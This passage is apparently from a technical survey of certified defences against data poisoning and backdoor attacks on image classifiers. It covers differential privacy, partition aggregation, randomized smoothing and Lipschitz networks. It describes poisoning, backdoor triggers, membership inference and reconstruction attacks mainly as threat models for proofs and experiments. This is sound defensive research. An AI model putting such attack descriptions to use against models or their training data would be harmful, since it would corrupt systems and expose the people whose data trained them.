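Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved an earlier bound on the attacker's overall success. The attacker tries to minimize a cost function, such as the model's average loss on images paired with the wrong labels the attacker wants it to predict. If the cost is never negative and $\delta = 0$, then $k$ changes to the training set can't reduce the average cost below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. Halving the cost takes at least seven changes at a budget of 0.1 but possibly only one at a budget of 1. With a positive $\delta$, enough changes could in principle reduce the cost to zero.

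They also attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. Neither used DP-SGD. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they fell well short of what the theory allows, so either better attacks exist or the bound is loose.

Xie and colleagues compared this kind of guarantee with certified predictions. They used federated learning, in which several users train a shared model without pooling their data. A smaller budget always improved the guarantee on the attacker's cost. That is less useful than it sounds, since a model that ignores its training data is impossible to poison. The number of changes that left predictions certifiably correct peaked at a middle budget, as the formula suggests:

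| One change means | Budget that certified the most changes, MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One example, with 10 users | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| All the data of one user, with 200 users | 0.63 | 0.15 |

These figures come from easy two-class tasks, distinguishing the digit 0 from the digit 1 or aeroplanes from birds, and the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. The best budget for a ten-class task could be quite different.

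On MNIST, with a privacy budget of about 0.4, the certificates covered up to about 12 altered examples under example-level privacy. Under user-level privacy, they covered up to about five malicious users, who together held roughly 1,250 examples. User-level privacy is a stronger guarantee at the same budget, so it certifies far more altered examples.

These counts treat an average over 1,000 trained models as the exact probability. Xie and colleagues also computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence, which requires shifting each probability by 0.048 in the unfavourable direction. At a budget of 0.36, that correction alone prevents any prediction from being certified against more than four altered examples.

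### A faulty group bound for DP-SGD

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) certified individual predictions of models trained with DP-SGD on one central dataset. They estimated $p_1$ and $p_2$ from either the share of models that vote for a class or the models' average scores. Their main improvement was to analyse the privacy loss of a group of $R$ examples directly, instead of multiplying the loss of one example by $R$.

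If each example enters a batch with probability $q$, at least one of $R$ examples enters it with probability $1 - (1-q)^R$. Liu and colleagues used this larger probability as the sampling rate in a standard privacy accountant and left the noise multiplier unchanged. They reported certificates against more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

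*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that the old formula wrongly allows for a shift of only $C$ in the sum of gradients. Clipping limits each example's effect on the sum to $C$, but several of the $R$ altered examples can land in the same batch and together shift it by up to $RC$. The paper's corrected version keeps the larger sampling rate and divides the noise multiplier by $R$. This is safe but very pessimistic, because it assumes that whenever one altered example is in the batch, all of them are.

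How much the error matters depends on the sampling rate. If batches of 128 are drawn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and ten of those images are altered, about 2.5% of batches contain at least one altered image, but only about 0.03% contain two or more. With a noise multiplier $\rho$ of 3, the quick estimate used earlier for training budgets suggests that the faulty formula understates the effect of 50 changes by about 7%, while the corrected formula can certify only a handful of changes. The radii that Liu and colleagues reported may therefore be roughly right if their batches were similarly small, although their proof doesn't establish them.

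### Privacy profiles

The 2026 paper avoids both the faulty formula and the pessimistic one by using the whole privacy profile of the training procedure. A procedure can satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy for many pairs $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, and its profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest such $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$.

The paper's CIFAR-10 networks used $\rho = 3$, a clipping norm of 1, batches of 128 and eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps. By the Gaussian approximation, one such run satisfies all of these guarantees at once:

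| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $\delta$ | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

A patient who worries about rare but disastrous leaks cares about guarantees with a tiny $\delta$. For a certificate, accepting a somewhat larger $\delta$ to get a smaller $\varepsilon$ is often worthwhile, because subtracting 0.004 from a probability of 0.9 barely changes it.

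Let $\delta_R(\varepsilon)$ be the profile for $R$ changes to the training set. The definition of differential privacy implies that, after the changes, the top class still has a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1 - \delta_R(\varepsilon))$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so the certificate can use whichever gives the highest value. The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the probability that the runner-up does *not* win. The prediction is safe if the two limits add up to more than 1:

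$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_1 - \delta_R(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_2 - \delta_R(\varepsilon)\right) > 1.$$

To obtain $\delta_R$, the method considers every way to divide $R$ changes into additions and removals, such as seven additions and three removals. For each combination, it represents one training step with two probability distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the real outcomes with and without the changes. These distributions account for the probability of each possible number of altered examples in the batch, which earlier formulas got wrong or simplified. A numerical accountant then combines all the steps. The paper shows that the result is tight, so a better certificate would require information about the network beyond its class probabilities.

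At these settings, the sampled noise behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\rho/q$ per step, and the certificate reduces to a familiar formula:

$$R < \frac{\rho}{2q\sqrt{T}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

This is the radius formula of randomized smoothing, with $\rho/(q\sqrt{T})$ in place of the smoothing noise and the radius measured in training examples instead of pixel distance. For the CIFAR-10 run, $\rho/(q\sqrt{T})$ is about 21 examples. The next table compares the formula with the simpler bound, which uses only the pair $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. The approximation overstates the values in the last column by a few percent.

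| $p_1$ and $p_2$ | Changes certified by the single pair | Changes certified by the whole profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 15 | 48 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 22 | 64 |

The training runs are the same in both columns, so the threefold gain comes entirely from better accounting. With 20 changes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the lower bound on the top class's probability is only about 0.04 using the single pair, but 0.63 using the whole profile.

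More training reduces the number of certified changes unless it also makes the models agree more often. At the same level of agreement, going from eight passes to 15 would reduce that number by about 27%.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

The main alternative, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), doesn't use differential privacy. It divides the training set into $N$ separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and takes a majority vote. An added or removed example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 90 of 100 models vote for one class and 10 for another, an attacker has to change at least 40 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against 39 added or removed examples. The certificate holds with certainty because the training is deterministic.

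Later variants improve the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data more finely and trains each model on a combination of small parts. This raised the certified share of test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) reports a further improvement.

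DPA also has a privacy profile if we imagine that it picks one of its $N$ models at random. For $R$ changes, $\delta$ is $R/N$ at every $\varepsilon \ge 0$, because an altered part of the training data may produce a completely different model. This profile is enough for a poisoning certificate but gives patients no useful privacy, because every scan goes into one model that trains on it without noise.

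PATE, a private training method, combines the two ideas by training "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and adding noise to their votes. Razmi, Lou and Xiong tested private methods against backdoor attacks and found PATE effective, which they attribute to this division of the data. Their evidence comes from these attack experiments rather than from certificates.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

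The 2026 paper compared DP-SGD with DPA using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 parts on MNIST. Every model was a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. The private models kept their batch-normalization statistics from pretraining, which preserves the privacy guarantee, and trained on 50 altered copies of each image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a prediction that survives $R$ changes. The profile method gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier accounting for DP-SGD.

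Pretraining makes this experiment possible, because one CIFAR-10 run has a budget of only about 0.15, and the networks trained from scratch in the accuracy tables already performed poorly at a budget of 1. The certificate covers only the images used for private training, so it does not protect against an attacker who alters the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining.

Estimating $p_1$ takes many trained models, and the number of models limits the certificate even when they all agree. At 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10, 100 unanimous models certify robustness to about 31 changes, 1,000 to about 51, and 10,000 to about 67. DPA with 100 parts can certify robustness to 49 changes if its models are unanimous.

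DPA also needs much less computation. Each of its models trains on a hundredth of the data for at most 400 passes, so the whole ensemble uses at most as much computation as 400 passes through the full dataset. One private model uses that much by itself, because it needs eight passes with 50 copies of each image. Training 1,000 private models for a certificate therefore takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as DPA. The models can be trained in parallel, and Liu and colleagues suggest training each one on a subset of the data to reduce the computation. The accounting adds a smaller amount, because certifying $R$ changes requires checking $R + 1$ combinations of additions and removals.

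Training many models on the same patients' scans also increases the total privacy budget, which Xie and colleagues calculate as the number of models times epsilon. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, certifying robustness to four malicious users at 80% confidence used a total budget of 10.15. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 paper, 1,000 runs at a budget of 0.15 each would total 150 by that method, or about 7 by the tighter Gaussian calculation.

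The poisoning certificate depends on the privacy budget of a single training run, but the patients' privacy depends on the combined budget of all the runs. A hospital that releases only one model can offer its patients a budget of 0.15, but it can't show which predictions would stay the same under poisoning. Releasing the whole ensemble lets it provide the certificates but raises the patients' budget to about 7.

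### Changing the training set and the test image together

A certificate against backdoor attacks has to cover changes to the training set and the test image at once. In the 2026 paper, the classifier is trained with DP-SGD and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the test image, as in randomized smoothing. Here $p_1$ is the probability of the top class over the randomness in training and in the test noise. Because privacy profiles can combine different kinds of noise, the accountant treats the noisy test image as one more step after training.

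In the Gaussian approximation, the two effects add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. For $R$ training changes and a test-image change of L2 size $r$, the total shift is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{R\,q\sqrt{T}}{\rho}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

standard deviations, and the prediction is safe if this is below $\frac{1}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2))$.

DPA combines with smoothing through a different formula. If $\delta_b$ is the profile of the noise on the test image, the joint profile is

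$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

With probability $R/N$, a randomly chosen model was trained on an altered part of the data, and the guarantee fails completely. Otherwise, only the change to the test image matters.

The next table applies both formulas to an image with $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, using $\sigma = 0.5$, the CIFAR-10 training settings above and 100 parts for DPA:

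| L2 size of the change to the test image | Training changes certified, DP-SGD | Training changes certified, DPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 47 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 16 |

Small changes to the test image reduce the certificates very little, and as the changes grow, DP-SGD's certificate shrinks less than DPA's. The table assumes equal probabilities for both methods, but in practice either could be less confident, because each DPA model trains on only 500 images and each private model trains with heavy noise.

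The paper reports joint experiments on both datasets and also tests a weaker attacker, who can only shift up to $R$ training images by a limited L2 distance. For this attacker, the method also adds Gaussian noise to the training images, which hides part of the change. The formula multiplies the privacy profile by a factor below 1, about 0.38 when the shift equals one standard deviation of the image noise. The printed proof derives this factor from the shift of one image. If all $R$ images move by the full distance, the combined change is up to $\sqrt{R}$ times as long, so the argument seems to need a larger factor or an extra step.

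A joint certificate covers a backdoor only if the trigger is small enough in L2. Turning a 3-by-3 patch of an MNIST image from black to white is an L2 change of 3. At $\sigma = 0.5$, that is well beyond what the method can certify for the image in the table, even if the training set is unaltered. The certificates therefore cover faint triggers spread across the image, but not the visible patches that many backdoor attacks use.

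## Certified robustness at small privacy budgets

A small privacy budget can strengthen a certificate against data poisoning, but it does not directly strengthen a certificate against altered test images. A developer who wants both strong privacy and large certified radii has to recover accuracy in some other way, for instance with more training data, public images, or a network whose design limits its sensitivity.

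### Which budgets count as strong

Ponomareva and colleagues sort privacy budgets into three tiers. A budget of 1 or less gives strong protection by the definition of differential privacy alone, though a large model may lose much of its accuracy. They call the protection reasonable for budgets above 1 and up to 10, but concede that this popular target has no documented basis. They don't accept a budget above 10 as evidence of anonymity by itself, and suggest further measures such as audits.

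The tiers assume that each person contributes at most one example. If a patient may contribute up to four scans, group privacy means a hospital needs a budget of about 0.25 per scan to reach the top tier.

Organizations often choose much larger budgets. The US Census Bureau used 12.2 for a release of demonstration data, and Apple has collected user data with budgets from 2 to 16 per user per day. Google trained a Spanish next-word model for its Gboard keyboard with a budget of 8.9 per device.

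Whether such a budget is good enough depends on the attack. The definition covers an attacker who knows every training example except one and wants to learn only whether that one was used. If the attacker accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, a budget of 1 limits the detection rate to about 2.7%, and a budget of 3 limits it to about 20%. At 7, the limit is above 99%. Ponomareva and colleagues cite audits in which attackers with this much knowledge did almost as well as the theory allows.

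Recovering a whole training example is much harder, and even very weak privacy guarantees interfere with it. In language models, a privacy budget of 320 cut the success of data extraction by a factor of 15, and a budget of a billion still reduced memorization.

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, tested reconstruction attacks on image classifiers with very small training sets. They took networks pretrained on related images (handwritten letters for MNIST, CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10) and trained a new last layer on 10 or 40 private images. Their attacker knows the released weights, the training procedure and the kind of data, but none of the private images. For the attack, they trained 2.56 million imitation classifiers on known images, then trained another network to reconstruct one of a classifier's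 training images from its weights.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded without differential privacy when chance matches were limited to 1%. The next column gives the largest privacy budget that kept its success rate to 1.5%, barely better than chance.

| Dataset | Private images | Success without privacy | Budget that stops the attack | Accuracy lost at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
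| MNIST | 10 | 43.1% | 7.2 | over 30 points |
| MNIST | 40 | 5.2% | 6.0 | just over 10 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.7% | 15.5 | over 30 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 4.5% | 41.8 | just over 10 points |

For these budgets, Maciazek and Allison set $\delta$ to $N^{-1.1}$, a common rule that gives an unusually large value of 0.08 for ten images. A budget of 7.2 is therefore a weaker guarantee here than in the earlier accuracy tables. The study also covers only one kind of attack, and a better one might succeed at the same budgets.

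A hospital that worries only about leaked images might accept a privacy budget of about 5. If a patient's presence in the data is itself a secret, as in a set of cancer scans, the hospital needs a budget close to 1.

### The lower bound on gradient noise

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that strong privacy requires a certain minimum noise multiplier $\rho$. It analyses training that shuffles the data, splits them into $M$ equal batches and uses each batch once per pass, as most software does.

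The proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows all the training examples except one. Subtracting the known gradients leaves one number per batch, which we can scale so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the unknown example is absent, all $M$ numbers are pure noise. If it is present, one of them, at a random position, is higher by $1/\rho$. The attacker simply looks at the largest number. Among $M$ standard Gaussian numbers the largest is typically a little below $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out. Hence either

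$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}},$$

or the attacker can bring the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate down to about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right),$$

where guessing gives a sum of 1.

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, $M$ is 390 and the floor is 0.29. Below the floor, the attacker reaches a sum of 0.56, and no correct calculation can give a budget under about 0.95. More data hardly lowers the floor, because it depends on the logarithm of $M$. With batches of 256, the floor is 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images.

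The theorem applies to a single pass through the data and an example whose gradient reaches the full clipping norm. A weaker version holds for independent sampling, where an example has about a 37% chance of appearing in no batch during a pass. The theorem's most debatable assumption is that the attacker sees all the intermediate updates. Publishing only the final network reveals less, but nobody has proved a tight bound on how much less for neural networks.

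At budgets of 1 or less, privacy accounting alone requires far more noise than the floor. With $\rho$ exactly at the floor of 0.29, epsilon is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25. The earlier MNIST example needed a $\rho$ of about 2 for a budget near 1.

The paper also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes, once without clipping or noise and once with both, at the floor:

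| Batch size | $\rho$ at the floor | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The paper treats the gap as a limit that more training can't overcome. The evidence for this is weak, since the learning rates came from runs without noise and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. De and colleagues did better than 43.4% at a budget of 1. They used a much larger noise multiplier than the floor, but with batches of thousands of images. In the table, a batch size of 512 also loses far less than one of 128.

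### More data and larger batches

Batch size matters because the network learns from the averaged gradient, whose noise has a standard deviation of $\rho C/B$. At a fixed budget and number of steps, a small batch can grow with hardly any increase in $\rho$, so the noise falls almost in proportion. Beyond some size, $\rho$ has to grow as fast as the batch, and a larger batch no longer reduces the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues put the turning point at roughly $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$ for $N$ training examples and $T$ steps. With 50,000 images, 2,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 1,100 images.

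A larger training set moves the turning point. The next table uses the Gaussian approximation for a budget of 1, 2,000 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.00001:

| Training images | Batch size | $\rho$ needed | Noise in the averaged gradient, in units of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 1.8 | 0.0036 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 16.7 | 0.0033 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.00036 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 16.7 | 0.00033 |

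Increasing the batch size tenfold removes less than a tenth of the noise if the dataset stays at 50,000 images, but nine tenths of it if the dataset also grows tenfold. Each step then takes ten times as much computation, and the larger dataset calls for a smaller $\delta$, which adds a little noise.

A developer can estimate how much data is enough before collecting it. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest assuming that, for a fixed number of steps, accuracy depends only on $\rho C/B$. The developer can then train with small batches, add different amounts of noise, and find the noise level below which accuracy stops improving. Tests on next-word prediction support the assumption, but very large batches sometimes hurt non-private image networks, so the assumption may not hold everywhere.

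The developer should plot certified accuracy against the noise. The acceptable noise level is probably lower for certified accuracy than for clean accuracy, because large certified radii are very sensitive to small losses of confidence.

### Pretraining on public images

A network pretrained on public images already recognises edges, textures and objects, so the developer may need to train only its last layer on private data. With such pretraining, De and colleagues lost little clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 1. *StraightDP* (2026), a paper on a method for training image generators privately, describes using public data at tight budgets as standard practice.

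Pretraining also helps with smoothing, because the developer can add Gaussian noise to public images as often as necessary without using any privacy budget. This teaches the network to handle noisy inputs before it sees a private scan. It is unknown how much certified accuracy this would preserve at a budget of 1. The closest evidence is DP-CERT's pretrained CIFAR-10 network, which had a budget of 3.

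One objection to pretraining on public data is that the data may be sensitive or shared without consent. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the line between public and private data is blurred and that context matters. A patient's photograph may be online because a relative posted it or because someone stole it. A pretrained network can memorize the photograph, and the hospital's epsilon covers only the scans used in private training. The pretrained weights are usually public already, so the hospital's own release exposes nobody in the public set any further, but that doesn't justify calling the complete model private.

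The other objection is that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are similar. Both contain everyday photographs of animals and vehicles, so this pairing is a best case for pretraining. The gain can vanish when the private images differ more from the pretraining images, as the experiment with rotated CIFAR-10 images suggested. Medical scans may differ from everyday photographs more than rotated photographs do.

Pretraining also makes it tempting to use very few private examples, but the noise does the most harm when there are few examples. Maciazek and Allison's networks had all been pretrained on closely related images, yet they lost 10 to 30 points or more at privacy budgets well above 1.

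### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change to its input. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and use that limit for both the privacy and robustness guarantees.

DP-SGD clips gradients because their maximum length isn't known in advance. In these networks it can be calculated, so the privacy part of the method uses the calculated bound instead of clipping. The length of the gradient for a fully connected layer's weights is at most the product of three quantities: the length of the loss gradient at the network's output, the amplification in the later layers, and the length of the layer's input. For the standard classification loss, the first is at most $\sqrt{2}$. The second is at most 1 by design. Without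 bias terms, the third is at most the length of the image, which for CIFAR-10 is at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $\sqrt{2} \times 55.4 \approx 78.4$ for any CIFAR-10 image.

Each training step averages the unclipped gradients and adds noise in proportion to this limit. It then shrinks any layer whose Lipschitz constant has grown past 1, which uses none of the privacy budget because it is post-processing. Training doesn't require a separate gradient for each example, so the extra computation doesn't grow with batch size.

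The weakness is that the noise is scaled to the worst-case gradient norm of 78.4. Béthune and colleagues measured a largest norm of 56 at the start of training, reasonably close to that bound, but gradients shrink as predictions improve while the noise stays the same. As a partial remedy, they propose clipping the loss gradient at the network's output, which is only ten numbers per image for CIFAR-10, though this brings back some bias.

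The same constant gives the certificate. Let $F_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$ for image $x$, let $y$ be the top class, and let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in L2. A change of size $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $\Lambda r$. The most harmful way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise a rival's by the same amount, $\Lambda r/\sqrt{2}$ each, which shrinks the gap between them by $\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda r$. The prediction therefore holds for every change smaller than

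$$R = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda}.$$

With $\Lambda = 1$ and a margin of 0.4, the radius is 0.28. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the general version. For L-infinity changes, the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, and $\Lambda$ is measured in that norm. Computing the certificate takes only one ordinary prediction.

The results so far are modest. Béthune and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining or augmentation. They varied the temperature, a setting of the loss that makes training push for wider margins as it rises. These are certified accuracies at a budget of 20:

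| Temperature | Clean accuracy | L2 size 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.22 | 44.4% | 24.9% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 38.4% | 30.9% | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| 5.40 | 32.5% | 28.8% | 25.5% | 19.7% |

The largest perturbation size here is a quarter of 0.25, the size at which DP-CERT certified twice as many images. DP-CERT used a far smaller privacy budget but had the help of pretraining. Even the best clean accuracy here is well below that of Tramèr and Boneh's fixed filters at a budget of 1. Béthune and colleagues present their results for MNIST, and for other budgets on CIFAR-10, as curves.

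The comparison at a privacy budget of 1 covers nine tabular datasets and measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 50% is guessing. Ordinary DP-SGD did better on six datasets, mostly by a point or less, and the method without clipping did better on two. The clearest win for the method without clipping, 75.1% to 66.8%, was on the smallest dataset, with 1,187 records, and its clearest loss was 82.2% to 90.0%. The method seems competitive on simple tasks at a small budget, but the limits of its architecture still hurt its image results. Better Lipschitz networks exist without privacy, and combining them with public pretraining is an obvious next step.

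Transformers need a different approach, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. *StraightDP* limits the size of the activations inside the network instead. This change alone improved ordinary DP training, and the gain grew as the noise increased. It doesn't bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant, so it provides no certificate of this kind.

### Choosing the settings together

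A developer who plans to use smoothing has to choose epsilon, the smoothing noise $\sigma$ and the clipping norm $C$ before the final run, and these choices affect one another. It makes sense to start with the total privacy budget and the size of input change to certify. For a change of size 0.5, the top class needs 97.7% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.25$, 84.1% at 0.5 and 69.1% at 1.0. A private network that is less sure of its answers may therefore do better with a larger $\sigma$, provided it can still recognise the images with that much noise.

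The network should train on noise of the same strength, so each candidate $\sigma$ needs its own training run. The noisy copies may also change the gradients' lengths, so a clipping norm that suits one $\sigma$ may not suit another. Ponomareva and colleagues choose $C$ by switching the gradient noise off, trying values a factor of ten apart, and keeping the smallest that lowers accuracy only slightly. They then calculate $\rho$ from the budget and tune the learning rate with the noise on. A higher learning rate can make up for a small $C$, but in an experiment they cite, accuracy collapsed once $C$ exceeded the gradients' lengths.

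This procedure aims for clean accuracy, which Bu and Zhang found to be a poor guide to robustness. The developer should therefore compare certified accuracies at the chosen size, including when tuning the learning rate.

If these trials run on the private scans, each one uses some of the budget. An unusual scan can change which setting wins, so the published setting reveals something about that scan. Papernot and Steinke showed this for small classifiers whose tuning runs were not private. Suppose a hospital tries three values of $\sigma$ with four learning rates each, and gives every run a budget of 1. The total budget for the twelve runs is 12 by simple addition, or about 4 by the tighter Gaussian calculation. To keep the total at 1, each run would get only about 0.26 and need more than three times as much gradient noise.

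Papernot and Steinke also found a method that uses less of the privacy budget. The developer draws the number of trials at random, picks the settings for each trial at random, and releases only the best model. The privacy loss then grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. The proof does not hold if each trial builds on the results of the last, as in the 30-trial search that Béthune and colleagues ran for each algorithm. Béthune and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from that search in their budgets.

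Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning on similar public data when possible and using the private data only for the final run. *StraightDP* takes all its settings from public data for this reason. However, a clipping norm that suits photographs may be wrong for scans. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers who tune on private data to state the budget for the final run and, ideally, a larger one that includes the tuning. Setting aside some patients' scans for validation doesn't avoid the privacy loss, because the training noise doesn't protect those patients and their scans still influence which model the hospital releases.
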